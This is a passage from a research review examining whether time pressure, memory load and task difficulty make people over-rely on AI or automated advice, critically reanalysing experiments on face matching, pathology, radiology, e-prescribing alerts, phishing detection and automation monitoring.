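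The exclusions may also have hidden some of the reliance the experiment was designed to detect. The researchers dropped three people, all from the hurried group, who in the second half either gave no responses or decided without uncovering any of the image. Someone who decides without looking while an aid is giving advice may be relying on it completely.

Late answers counted as judgements that the bag was safe. This could have added to the hurried group's misses and made its members seem more reluctant to report a threat than they were.

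The published analysis reports results separately for bags with threats and safe bags, but not for right and wrong advice. The averages imply that accuracy on safe bags was 86.7% without the aid and 82.6% with it, while accuracy on bags with threats stayed at about 90%. People probably followed some of the false alarms. The aid missed only two threats per person, so the experiment had little chance of showing whether hurried people are more likely to overlook a threat the aid missed.

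In a later study by Rieger and Manzey, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people searched for letters in simulated medical images, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure reduced the sensitivity of people working alone but not of those with the aid, whether the time limit changed from trial to trial or from block to block. The aid therefore seemed to offset the harm of hurrying, but people using it still had lower sensitivity than the aid alone at both time limits.

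Participants searched less when they were hurried and when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey interpret this as a sign that participants followed the aid without checking thoroughly. Hua and colleagues cite the shorter searches as evidence of greater reliance under time pressure, but Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey as having observed reduced reliance.

A shorter search doesn't show that hurried people have become more willing to follow advice, because they search less even without an aid. Stable performance doesn't show it either. As in the earlier 100-case X-ray example, hurried people make more mistakes of their own, so an aid has more mistakes to correct even if they follow it no more readily than before.

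### Two seconds to compare two faces

Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment can help separate these possibilities, because participants gave a first answer on every trial. Each of the 129 participants judged 78 pairs of photographs, 26 at each display time (2, 5 or 10 seconds). Half the pairs showed the same person and half showed two different people.

The simulated facial recognition system was right on 72 of the 78 pairs, or 92.3%, and the researchers told participants this figure. They based its answers on those of a real system that had classified every pair correctly, then reversed six answers on pairs that were hard for that system to classify. Each participant saw two of these errors at each display time, one on a matching pair and one on a non-matching pair.

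Advice raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. The table combines the published results with figures calculated from them. Figures marked ≈ are estimates based on rounded averages.

| Measure | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answers that were right | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Gain from advice, in percentage points | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.2 |
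| Switches, as a share of all trials | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| First answers that disagreed with the system | ≈36% | ≈33% | ≈33% |
| Switches, as a share of disagreements | ≈50% | ≈51% | ≈45% |
| Relative fall in accuracy after wrong advice | 44% | 45% | 31% |
| Wrong recommendations that ended in a wrong answer | ≈77% | ≈76% | ≈65% |

The advice helped most when people had the least time to look, and the difference in gains between 2 and 10 seconds was statistically significant (p = .005). The advice made up for most of the harm from the shorter display time, since final accuracy was only about 2 points lower at 2 seconds than at 10. But final accuracy remained far below the system's own 92.3% at every display time.

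People also switched more often when they had less time. Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance, but point out that hurried people made more errors in their first answers and so disagreed more often with a highly accurate system. The estimates in the table suggest that these extra disagreements explain about half of the rise in switching when viewing time was cut from 10 seconds to 2. The other half would reflect greater willingness to switch when they disagreed, but this part is small and uncertain.

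The researchers had also predicted that time pressure would make people accept more of the system's errors. To test this, they measured how much accuracy fell after people saw wrong advice. It fell at every display time, but not significantly more under time pressure (p = .29). Each condition had only two wrong recommendations, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference, as the earlier power calculation showed.

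The test also compares falls in accuracy in percentage points, although hurried people had fewer right answers to lose. On wrong-advice trials, about 41% of first answers were right at 2 seconds, compared with about 51% at 10 seconds. Accuracy then fell by roughly 18 and 16 points, respectively, which is 44% of the initially right answers at 2 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. Even on the generous assumption that every answer is independent, the difference between these two percentages is only about twice its standard error, so it is suggestive at best.

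When the advice was wrong, accuracy averaged across first and final answers fell significantly as display time became shorter (p < .001). In the final answers, over-reliance was about 65% at 10 seconds and 77% at 2 seconds. Most of this difference was already present in the first answers, which people gave before seeing the advice. Hurried people therefore missed more of the system's errors mainly because they had misjudged more of the faces on their own.

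The errors were also unusually hard to catch. Across the three display times, participants' first answers were right on only about 45% of wrong-advice trials, below the 50% expected from guessing. The pairs that were difficult for the real system apparently misled people too. An organisation that relies on human reviewers to catch such errors would therefore need them to judge the cases they are worst at judging.

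Participants had only a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong. When they disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer about 49% of the time if it was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong. Their confidence in their first answer predicted switching better than whether the advice was right. When their first answer was a guess, they switched on 30% of trials with right advice and 33% of trials with wrong advice. When they were definitely sure, they switched on 6.7% of trials in both cases.

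This is what one would expect from people who could no longer see the faces and had only a fading impression of them and a sense of how sure they were. The experiment therefore can't show how well hurried people would check a verdict against the evidence itself.

When participants and the system disagreed, the system was right about 90% of the time, and participants knew its overall accuracy. As in the 100-case example, they would have scored highest by always switching to the system's answer, but they would have caught none of its errors.

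The benefit of advice under time pressure may depend on how hard the task is. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers used a different face-matching test, and the results went in the predicted direction but weren't statistically significant, despite a large sample. Participants had done unexpectedly well without help, so there was little room for the system to improve their answers. The researchers then chose harder pairs and preregistered the new experiment, recording their plans before collecting the data. The positive result therefore applies to faces that people find difficult to match. Similarly, the benefit in the 2013 target-detection study was smaller for easy targets.

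### Pathologists with a countdown

Most of these participants had no training in the task, but Rosbach and colleagues recruited 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff. Of these 28, 15 had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without AI and again with it two weeks later, half of them under a 10-second countdown.

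*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* gave participants a ten-second countdown for each estimate. The researchers first calculated that entering an estimate would take about seven seconds, but pilot participants found that limit too short. They then chose ten seconds, the average time taken by the fastest person in the pilot. After 7.5 seconds, the software blurred the image and, in the second round, the AI's output too. Participants could still answer after the countdown ended, but by then they had been without a clear view for 2.5 seconds.

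To measure reliance, the researchers compared each person's final estimate with her own first estimate and with the AI's:

alignment = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts, not its direction. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI says 60% and her final estimate is 50%, she has moved halfway and her alignment is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. Alignment is 0 if she keeps her first estimate and 1 if she adopts the AI's. The published test implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.10 for the rise in alignment under time pressure, from 0.49 to 0.55.

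The formula can give misleading results because it ignores direction. If the same pathologist moves away from the AI and answers 30%, her alignment is still a positive 0.25. If she overshoots and answers 80%, it is 0.67, the same as if she had moved two thirds of the way. The weight of advice would show both the move away and the overshoot, because it would be −0.5 in the first case and 2 in the second.

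The two-week gap between estimates is a more serious problem. A pathologist who ignored the AI and estimated every image afresh would still differ from her old estimates, because people are inconsistent at this task. If her new estimates tended to land about as far from her old ones as from the AI's, her alignment would average about 0.5. The observed average of 0.49 therefore doesn't show that participants gave the AI half the weight.

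Time pressure could also raise the score without increasing reliance. Participants saw the same images under the countdown in both rounds, so if hurrying makes estimates more erratic, their first and second estimates will differ more. The formula counts that extra difference as a response to the AI. A comparison group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much alignment arises this way.

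Rosbach and colleagues (2026) also used a regression to predict people's final estimates from their first estimates and the AI's, which avoids the problem of direction. The AI's estimate had nearly as much weight as a person's own. Its weight increased under time pressure but remained slightly lower than that of the person's own estimate.

The gap between rounds affects this analysis too. The AI's estimate and a fresh look at the image both depend on how many tumour cells the image contains, so the AI's figure can help predict the second estimate of someone who never read it. If hurried first estimates are less consistent, they will predict the second ones less well, and the AI will appear more influential. Participants were more accurate with AI than without it, so they probably did use its estimates, but it is less certain that they used them more when hurried.

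### Right answers overturned

The researchers also counted how often people changed a right estimate to a wrong one after the AI gave a wrong estimate. They treated an estimate as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing. These changes occurred in 19 of 280 estimates without the countdown, or about 7%, and in 19 of 280 with it.

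The identical counts don't rule out an effect. If all the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±4 percentage points. Time pressure could therefore have raised the true rate from 7% to 11% without the experiment detecting it.

The 25% threshold matters in clinical practice, but it makes the measure insensitive to many changes. If the true figure is 60%, someone who moves from 58% to 30% under the AI's influence still counts as right, but if the true figure is 27%, a move from 26% to 24% counts as an overturned answer. Some people would also have crossed the threshold by chance after two weeks.

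The 7% is also not an over-reliance rate, because the 280 estimates include all those for which the AI was right. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for one image in five, 56 recommendations would have been wrong, and the 19 overturned answers would be 34% of them.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe, though not more frequent. Among the overturned answers, final estimates were further from the truth under the countdown. But there were only 19 such estimates per condition, so a few large errors could account for the difference. The size of each error also depends on how wrong the AI was about that image. Following the AI to the same extent produces a larger error when its estimate is off by 40 points than when it is off by 10.

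The statistical analysis in the 2024 paper also has a problem. It reports a test with 1 and 108 degrees of freedom, which describe how much independent information a test uses. Since all 28 people worked in all four conditions, the usual test would compare each person's results across conditions and have 1 and 27 degrees of freedom. Hua and colleagues' comparison of first and final answers, for example, has 1 and 128 for 129 people. The figure of 108 equals 28 × 4 − 4, as if 112 different people had each worked in one condition.

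If that is what the researchers did, the mistake probably didn't create false positives. Some people are consistently better at the task than others, and a test that doesn't account for who gave which answers treats these differences as noise, which usually makes it harder to detect a real effect of AI or time pressure. The test of alignment in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* doesn't have this problem, because it compares each person with themselves and has 27 degrees of freedom.

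### Did hurry reduce confirmation bias?

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* is mainly about confirmation bias, which in this experiment means accepting wrong advice more readily because it resembles one's own mistake. The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen this bias. They selected cases where a person's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the person's final estimate were all too high or all too low, and the final estimate was off by more than 5 points. They tested whether people's final estimates were further from the AI's when their first estimates had been further from it.

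For each extra point between a person's first estimate and the AI's, their final estimate was 0.65 points further from the AI's without the countdown and 0.56 points further with it. The researchers compared these figures and concluded that time pressure had weakened confirmation bias, but they did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

A rise in reliance would produce the same result, even among people who don't favour advice that resembles their own answers. If someone always moves 35% of the way towards the AI's answer, however large the gap, 65% of the gap remains and the figure is 0.65. If they always move 44% of the way, the figure is 0.56.

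The researchers recognised that fixed weights could produce this kind of pattern, so they ran a second analysis. In it, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 when it was close to the person's own and 0.43 when it was further away, which is better evidence of confirmation bias. But they didn't separate these results by time pressure, so they can't show whether time pressure weakened the bias.

In the same data, the pathologists' average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. If they did give more weight to the AI when hurried, there is little evidence that lower confidence was the reason.

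### Does expertise protect people?

Rosbach and colleagues found that people relied less on the AI if they had more professional experience or had been more confident when working alone, but people who were more confident while working with the AI relied on it more. Confidence in a final answer may therefore be a poor sign that someone checked the image independently, because agreeing with the AI can make people feel sure.

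Experience doesn't prevent large errors, even without a countdown. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings after right advice | Right ratings after wrong advice |
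|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than their colleagues, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. These figures can't be compared directly with the pathologists' 7%, because they count every wrong rating after wrong advice, including those the radiologists would have given anyway. The 7% counts only right answers that changed, as a share of all estimates. Still, the radiologists' results show that professionals can miss many of an AI's errors even without a countdown. It is much less certain how many more errors they miss with one, because the pathology evidence comes from 28 people making one kind of estimate.

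## Does holding something in memory make people worse at judging AI recommendations?

Memory load has been studied much less than time pressure in experiments with AI advice. In two experiments, people held digits in mind while they responded to an AI system. In one, the load lowered trust in the AI under some conditions, and in the other it raised trust. Neither study reports how often people accepted wrong recommendations. The best evidence that a second task makes people miss errors is therefore indirect, and comes from studies in which people looked for fraudulent emails or monitored older automated systems.

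### Nine digits and a water network

Zhou, Arshad and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Uncertainty and Cognitive Load on User Trust*, asked 42 people to budget for the inspection of a city's water pipes. Participants saw a graph showing what share of failing pipes each of two machine-learning models would find for a given length of pipe inspected. They chose a model and estimated how much pipe to inspect. A simulated assistant recommended an answer, which they could accept, change or ignore. Throughout each task they remembered three, five, seven or nine random digits, which they recited at the end.

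The graph came in three versions. One had a plain line for each model, and the other two added a band of uncertainty around each line. Zhou and colleagues call the version with separate bands "risk" and the version with overlapping bands "ambiguity". Those terms normally distinguish known from unknown probabilities, which has little to do with whether two bands overlap. Overlap mainly makes it harder to see which model is better. Each person completed 36 tasks, three for every combination of graph and load. After each task, they rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 9.

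When the graph showed overlapping bands, people trusted the assistant less while holding nine digits in memory than while holding three (p < .001). The paper reports no significant effect of memory load with the other two graphs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people with little memory to spare couldn't make sense of the overlapping bands, and that people trust a system less when they don't understand it.

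They also conclude that showing uncertainty raises trust under low load and lowers it under high load, but their tests support only part of this. Under low load (three digits), trust was higher for overlapping bands than for separate ones, but they report no significant difference between either and the plain graph. Under high load (nine digits), trust was significantly lower for separate bands than for the plain graph. The significant drop in trust from low to high load, however, occurred with overlapping bands.

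These results don't show whether load made people worse at catching errors. The assistant always gave a recommendation of average accuracy, and no answer was simply right or wrong because the decisions were about future pipe failures. Lower trust might therefore have been an improvement or a mistake. Trust ratings also don't measure whether people followed the recommendation. Someone struggling to remember nine digits may give the assistant a 4 and still accept its figure because she has nothing better.

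The size of the load is also uncertain, because the paper doesn't report how many digits people recalled. They had to remember up to nine digits while they answered questions about the graph, read the recommendation and made their estimate. If some stopped trying to remember them, as Ball and colleagues' participants may have done with eight digits, the effect of load would look smaller than it was.

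### AI experts and human experts

De Marco, Indraccolo and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI Under Pressure*, found that memory load increased trust in AI. Their participants faced 36 dilemmas: 12 about entertainment, 12 about legal, financial or medical matters, and 12 about morals. For each one, they chose between two answers, one supposedly from an AI system with expertise in the subject and the other from a human expert. One group memorised an eight-digit string before each dilemma and recalled it after choosing, while the other had no memory task.

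This result comes from a conference abstract, which gives no sample size, recall rate or effect size. Memory load could also have produced the result without making anyone trust the AI more. De Marco and colleagues assigned the AI label at random, so people who ignore the labels will pick the AI's answer half the time. If people without a memory load prefer human experts and choose the AI 40% of the time, and load makes people overlook the labels on half the dilemmas, the AI's share rises to 45%. An increase from 55% to 60% would be harder to explain this way, but the abstract doesn't report the percentages.

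Participants also could not reject both experts, so choosing the AI more often meant choosing the human expert less often. That preference is weak evidence of whether they would give up their own judgement for the AI's. And because the labels were random, the AI's answers were as good as the human's, so choosing them more often would not make participants' answers worse on average.

### Acceptance, discrimination and learning

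Memory load might make people accept more of an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. It might also make them worse at telling right advice from wrong, or slower to learn how reliable the AI is.

Acceptance rates for right and wrong advice distinguish greater acceptance from poorer discrimination, but slower learning only shows up over a series of cases, and only if people find out whether the AI was right. A common model of learning represents it like this:

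new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The estimate is how often the reviewer expects the AI to be right, and the outcome is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. A reviewer with a learning rate of 0.2 moves a fifth of the way towards each new outcome. If memory load halves the rate to 0.1, her average estimate changes as follows:

| Cases with feedback | AI right 60% of the time, she expected 90%: no load | Same AI, under load | AI right 90% of the time, she expected 60%: no load | Same AI, under load |
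|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 70% | 78% | 80% | 72% |
| 10 | 63% | 70% | 87% | 80% |
| 20 | 60% | 64% | 90% | 86% |

Memory load keeps a participant's trust too high if the AI is worse than she expected, and too low if it is better. Two experiments could therefore find opposite effects of load on trust even if load impaired learning equally in both. This probably doesn't explain the disagreement between Zhou and colleagues and De Marco and colleagues, because neither team set out to measure learning, and most of the dilemmas De Marco and colleagues used had no right answer to learn from.

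*How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (*Human Factors*, August 2026) examines whether load affects some of the ways people update their trust from trial to trial more than others. Its subtitle refers to evidence for "selective pathway effects". This might mean, for example, that people under load still react to an error they have just seen but lose track of the AI's record over many cases. They would then become suspicious briefly after each mistake but go back to trusting a system that kept making them.

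### Other uses of the term "cognitive load"

Some studies mention cognitive load in their titles or abstracts but did not give people anything extra to remember. You, Yang and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic versus Human Advice*, ran five experiments in which people received identical advice from either an algorithm or a human. People generally followed the algorithm more, even after seeing a summary of its past prediction errors. This preference weakened when the record of past performance was more elaborate. The researchers suggest that the elaborate format imposed a greater cognitive load, which interfered with taking advice.

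Load is a proposed explanation here. The elaborate format also told people more about how the adviser had performed, which could have changed their opinion of it without any load. Another of their findings counts against the idea that people rely on algorithms to save effort. People who liked demanding thought less had a weaker preference for the algorithm, although they should be the most eager to save effort.

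Logg and Leitao (2023), in *Increasing Algorithm Appreciation*, registered an experiment that seems closer to the question. It follows an earlier study in which they varied cognitive load and looked at people's decisions to use an algorithm. But the registration is only a plan, so it provides no evidence about the effect of load. Cao (2026), in *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, registered a plan to study about 600 people and vary whether the AI's recommendation is right, which the two experiments with digits did not do. The load in Cao's study comes from the difficulty of the task, and Voorter's thesis used a timer as its "cognitive load."

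"Workload" is an even broader term because it can mean a faster pace, a harder main task or several tasks at once. *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024) and *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025) both study how workload affects reliance on AI. Their findings apply to memory load only if the experimenters increased the demand on participants' memory.

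### Spotting phishing emails

The clearest evidence that remembering digits weakens people's checking comes from a study without AI advice. *Phishing detection in multitasking contexts* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments in which people judged emails while holding information in memory for another task. A heavier memory load made them detect phishing less accurately. The heavier load was eight digits and the lighter was two, according to LeadingAge Ohio's *Beware Phishing Scams* (2025).

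The effect may be small. Mr Branding's *Under Pressure, Even Trained Users Miss the Signs of Phishing* (2025), a blog post produced with the help of generative AI, reports more than 900 participants and, in the first experiment, an effect of load on accuracy of β = −.124 (p = .049). The p-value is barely below the usual threshold for statistical significance. If β is a standardised coefficient, load accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in accuracy.

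A drop in overall accuracy can't establish LeadingAge Ohio's claim that busy workers are "far more likely to fall for" phishing, because accuracy would also fall if memory load made people suspicious of more genuine emails.

Lu and colleagues' most useful finding for AI review is that reminding people to watch for phishing improved their accuracy and reduced the harm from memory load. Their experiments draw on a theory that a person's goals compete for attention and fade unless something brings them back to mind. According to this theory, someone trying to remember digits may still be able to spot a suspicious link but forget to look for one. A reminder doesn't free up any memory, so the improvement suggests that people under load were able to check better than they had been doing. They may also have responded to the reminder by giving up on the digits, which could be checked from their recall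 rates.

If memory load works by making people forget to check, most experiments with AI advice will underestimate its effect. Participants are told that their task is to judge recommendations, and they are prompted to do so on every trial. A doctor who reads an AI-written summary to choose a drug has a different main goal and can easily forget to check the summary.

However, the emails came without a recommendation about whether they were genuine, so participants had no adviser to defer to. The study can show that memory load makes people worse at separating good material from bad, but not that it makes them more willing to accept an AI's opinion.

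### Watching over automation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people did have an automated system to rely on. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice the malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the automation caught stayed constant at a high or low level for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

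When operators had other work besides monitoring, those using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures after about 20 minutes than those using automation with varying reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues call this neglect of a steady system complacency. It did not appear when monitoring was the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the automation's reliability.

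This is stronger evidence about catching a system's errors than either digit experiment, because the researchers counted actual failures of the automation. But the errors are omissions, so this doesn't show whether people under load also accept more wrong answers from a system.

The extra work of tracking and fuel management also took up the operators' eyes and hands, not only their memory. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, point out that earlier studies of this kind always put the automated task at the edge of the display, away from the manual tasks. An operator could miss a failure there simply because she was looking elsewhere.

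Some operators in the constant group had automation that was consistently poor. If they had recognised this, they would have had good reason to watch the gauges more closely. The manual tasks may have kept them from noticing how much the automation missed, or they may have known but lacked the time to check. Asking operators to estimate how many malfunctions the automation caught would help to distinguish these explanations.

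### Handing over part of the job

People who are busy may also give work to a computer and stop checking it. In *Offloading under cognitive load* (Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), participants tracked moving discs. Each trial had 19 identical discs, six of which were targets, and people chose how many targets to follow for 11 seconds. They did 25 trials alone, then 50 with a computer partner that tracked whichever targets they left.

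| Experiment | Targets tracked alone | Targets tracked with the computer | Accuracy alone | Own accuracy with the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 people, not told how good the computer was | 3.42 | 2.68 | 94% | 97% |
| 26 people, told it was flawless | 3.35 | 2.19 | 93% | 97% |

Participants each handed about one of the six targets to the computer and tracked the rest more accurately. Despite its title, the study can't show how load affects this choice, because the task was equally demanding throughout. It can't show over-reliance either, because the computer never made a mistake and people would have done best to give it all six targets.

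In the first experiment, 19% of participants said they had tried to monitor the computer's accuracy but stopped after a few trials because it was doing well. Nobody reported monitoring it throughout. This was sensible because the computer made no errors, but if it had begun to fail on trial 20, participants might well not have noticed.

*A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm* (Wahn and Schmitz, 2024) added a second task. People who handed all six targets to the computer could spend the trial on a mental rotation puzzle on paper. When they were paid 10 cents for each correct puzzle, they handed over all the targets on 51% of trials if they knew nothing about the computer's accuracy and on 82% if they knew it was flawless. When they knew it was flawless but were not paid for the puzzles, they did so on 57% of trials. In the earlier study, which offered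 no puzzle, participants always kept some targets for themselves.

The puzzles required people to look away from the screen, so those who took them could no longer check the computer. They weren't short of memory capacity when they chose the puzzles. Many said they wanted to avoid boredom, and others wanted the money or trusted the computer. People can therefore stop checking a computer simply because they would rather do a second task. But the experimenters allowed the puzzles only after a complete handover, so we can't tell from this study how much people would have kept checking if they could have done both.

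### Simulated people under simulated load

In Glinkowski's thesis at Delft, AI personas of young adults judged whether AI-written statements were true under no, low or high load. High load reduced their accuracy and confidence. Low load did not significantly affect either, and load had no significant effect on whether the personas would share the statements.

The pattern looks human, possibly because language models learn from text that contains many descriptions of distracted people making mistakes. A model playing a distracted young adult may give worse answers because they fit the role. The extra tasks might also reduce its accuracy by adding irrelevant text to its input. This differs from running out of working memory, because the digits stay in the model's input and it doesn't have to keep rehearsing them as a person would.

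A larger simulation, with thousands of personas, wouldn't help, because a precise estimate of how one model responds to a set of prompts could still be wrong about people. Glinkowski himself warns against treating the results as direct evidence about real young adults. A simulation like this can help researchers find confusing instructions or come up with a hypothesis, but they still have to test the hypothesis on people.

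### Memory load under a deadline

None of the experiments described here varies memory load and a time limit independently. Zhou and colleagues encouraged everyone to work as quickly as possible, so their participants felt some time pressure at every level of memory load, and its effect can't be separated from that of memory load. The "pressure" in De Marco and colleagues' title refers to holding eight digits in memory.

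The gap matters because unhurried people may make up for a memory load by taking longer. If a reviewer holding seven digits in memory spends 16 seconds on each X-ray instead of her usual 12 and catches as many of the AI's errors as before, an experiment without a deadline will show no effect of load on her accuracy.

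## Does a harder task have the same effect as an added load?

A reviewer may struggle with an X-ray because the fracture is faint, or because she is trying to remember seven digits while looking at an obvious one. Some researchers treat a harder task as a form of cognitive load, but the difference matters for AI advice. She could recognise the obvious fracture if she stopped trying to remember the digits, whereas she may be unable to judge the faint one however hard she tries.

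### Difficulty, effort and added load

Difficulty is a property of the case, added load is an extra demand the experimenter places on the reviewer, and effort is how much work she puts in. A harder case usually requires more effort and also makes her less likely to know the answer. She may respond with more effort, or with less if she gives up and accepts the AI's recommendation.

Suppose an AI is wrong about 100 plain X-rays and 100 faint ones. On her own, a reviewer would judge 80 of the plain ones and 55 of the faint ones correctly. When she sees the AI's advice, she gives up a quarter of her right answers in each set, which leaves 60 on the plain X-rays and about 41 on the faint ones. Over-reliance, measured as the share of these X-rays she ends up getting wrong, is therefore 40% on the plain set and 59% on the faint set. The difference comes entirely from her lower unaided accuracy on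 the faint X-rays, since she gives up the same share of right answers in both sets.

Like a harder task, an added load can lower people's accuracy without AI help, but the experimenter can show the same X-rays and the same AI errors with and without the load. Changing the difficulty means changing the X-rays, and the AI's mistakes on difficult ones may be harder to spot for reasons unrelated to the reviewer's state of mind.

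Zhang and colleagues separate several sources of difficulty. A person may lack knowledge of the subject, the task may take a lot of work, or a case may have more than one plausible answer. A long maze is difficult only because it takes a lot of work, so nearly anyone can solve it with enough time. More time doesn't help someone who lacks the necessary knowledge, such as what a fracture looks like. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often leave difficulty out when they measure reliance, although people without expertise tend to rely on AI more as tasks become more complex, which may be reasonable if the AI knows more than they do.

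### Prescribing with faulty alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one dangerous mistake, such as a drug that interacted badly with another. The students were told not to prescribe any medicine they believed to be a mistake. They used a simulated version of the alert software found in many hospitals, an older kind of decision support. For three patients the alerts were correct. For another three, the software gave no warning about the real mistake and raised a false alarm about a safe medicine. For the remaining three, it was off. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong, could look up any medicine in a built-in drug reference and had no time limit.

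Low-complexity scenarios contained three medicines and three other relevant facts, such as allergies or test results. High-complexity scenarios contained eight medicines and nine other facts. A third version added an interruption to a low-complexity scenario. While the student was consulting drug information, the software interrupted her with a dose calculation that required her to find and remember three pieces of information. Every student did one scenario for each combination of software and complexity.

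| Scenario | Mistakes missed, no alerts | Mistakes missed, correct alerts | Mistakes missed, faulty alerts | Safe medicine left out, no alerts | Safe medicine left out after a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Low, with interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| High complexity | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Correct alerts more than halved the number of mistakes that students missed, while faulty software raised the share they missed by nearly 30 percentage points. Most students also followed the false alerts. When the software was faulty, neither complexity nor interruptions significantly changed how often students missed mistakes or followed false alerts. Judging from the published p-values, complexity is unlikely to have raised either error rate by more than about 7 points.

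Lyell and colleagues suspect that their two levels of complexity were too similar, because students without alerts missed almost as many mistakes in the simple scenarios as in the complex ones. However, a second paper from the same experiment, *The effect of cognitive load and task complexity on automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2018), found that students experienced the complex scenarios as significantly more demanding. The extra medicines seem to have added work without making the dangerous one much harder to recognise, so this comparison is closer to an added load than most changes in difficulty are. Over-reliance did not rise in the complex scenarios.

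The students could compensate for the harder task by taking longer, though, because they didn't have to finish every scenario in the same time. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for a simple scenario and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a complex one. They did spend less time on each medicine in the complex scenarios, at 41 seconds compared with 55 in the simple ones.

The interruption is weak evidence about memory load. Students finished the dose calculation before they returned to prescribing, and their half-completed order was still on the screen, so they had little to remember while judging the medicines. The interruption was also triggered by consulting drug information, and the researchers had to exclude students who never triggered it, 36 in the scenario without alerts but only 4 in the one with faulty alerts. The 54.8% in the table therefore probably comes from students who were more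 inclined than average to check.

Earlier studies used "complexity" to mean different things. Lyell and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people watched a system for dangerous readings. The simple version showed gauges with the danger zones marked. The complex version showed raw numbers, and people had to remember the critical values for four kinds of measurement, so the complexity was itself a memory load. People did worse in the complex version. Goddard and colleagues had family doctors choose prescriptions for cases that a panel had graded by difficulty. Harder cases lowered the doctors' unaided accuracy but did not affect how often they followed bad advice.

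### Did low load cause the errors?

The 2018 paper tested whether high cognitive load explained the students' over-reliance. But students who missed a dangerous mistake had significantly lower measured load than those who caught it.

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, explain this with the idea of a "cognitive miser", someone who settles for quick, adequate thinking to avoid slower, more accurate thinking. In this account, students let the alerts replace their own search for mistakes. The software had logged every use of the drug reference, so the researchers could see who checked. These figures leave out the interrupted scenarios:

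| | No alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the reference for the dangerous medicine | 47.1% | 15.4% |
| Missed the mistake after opening it | 35.4% | 45.9% |
| Missed the mistake without opening it | 57.5% | 82.8% |

When the software was on but raised no alert about the dangerous medicine, a third as many students looked the medicine up as when the software was off. In scenarios where students used the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it when they had no alerts, 26.6% when the alerts were faulty and 18.2% when the alerts were correct. Since the researchers assigned the alerts, it is fair to conclude that decision support reduced checking.

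Less checking may not explain all the extra errors. If the faulty software had only led fewer students to open the reference, and error rates among those who opened it and those who didn't had stayed the same as without alerts, students would have missed 54% of the mistakes, but they missed 77%. Students who didn't open the reference caught far fewer mistakes from their own knowledge when the software was on, perhaps because they also thought less about each medicine. The calculation assumes that students who stopped looking things up knew as much as those who never looked them up. If they knew less, reduced checking explains more of the extra errors.

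Nearly half of those who opened the reference when the software was faulty still missed the mistake, which Lyell and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". They found that the same proportion of students who looked up a medicine that had triggered a false alert still left it out.

The low load seems more likely to be a result of not checking than a cause of missing mistakes. A student who spots a dangerous interaction has to read about it and decide which drug to drop, which is more work than looking nothing up and noticing nothing wrong. This would also explain why measured load did not differ between students who obeyed a false alert and those who rejected it, since the alert made both groups stop and decide.

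The miser account is compatible with this, because it also assumes that students could have tried harder but chose not to. But the correlation gives no reason to think that keeping reviewers busier would make them more careful.

### Workload before the advice appears

Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring workload before people saw the AI's advice. Their 34 participants each identified the objects in 240 photographs blurred with visual noise, choosing from four options such as boat or dog. They had six seconds to give a first answer, then saw the AI's answer and had six more seconds to give a final one. The AI was right 80% of the time.

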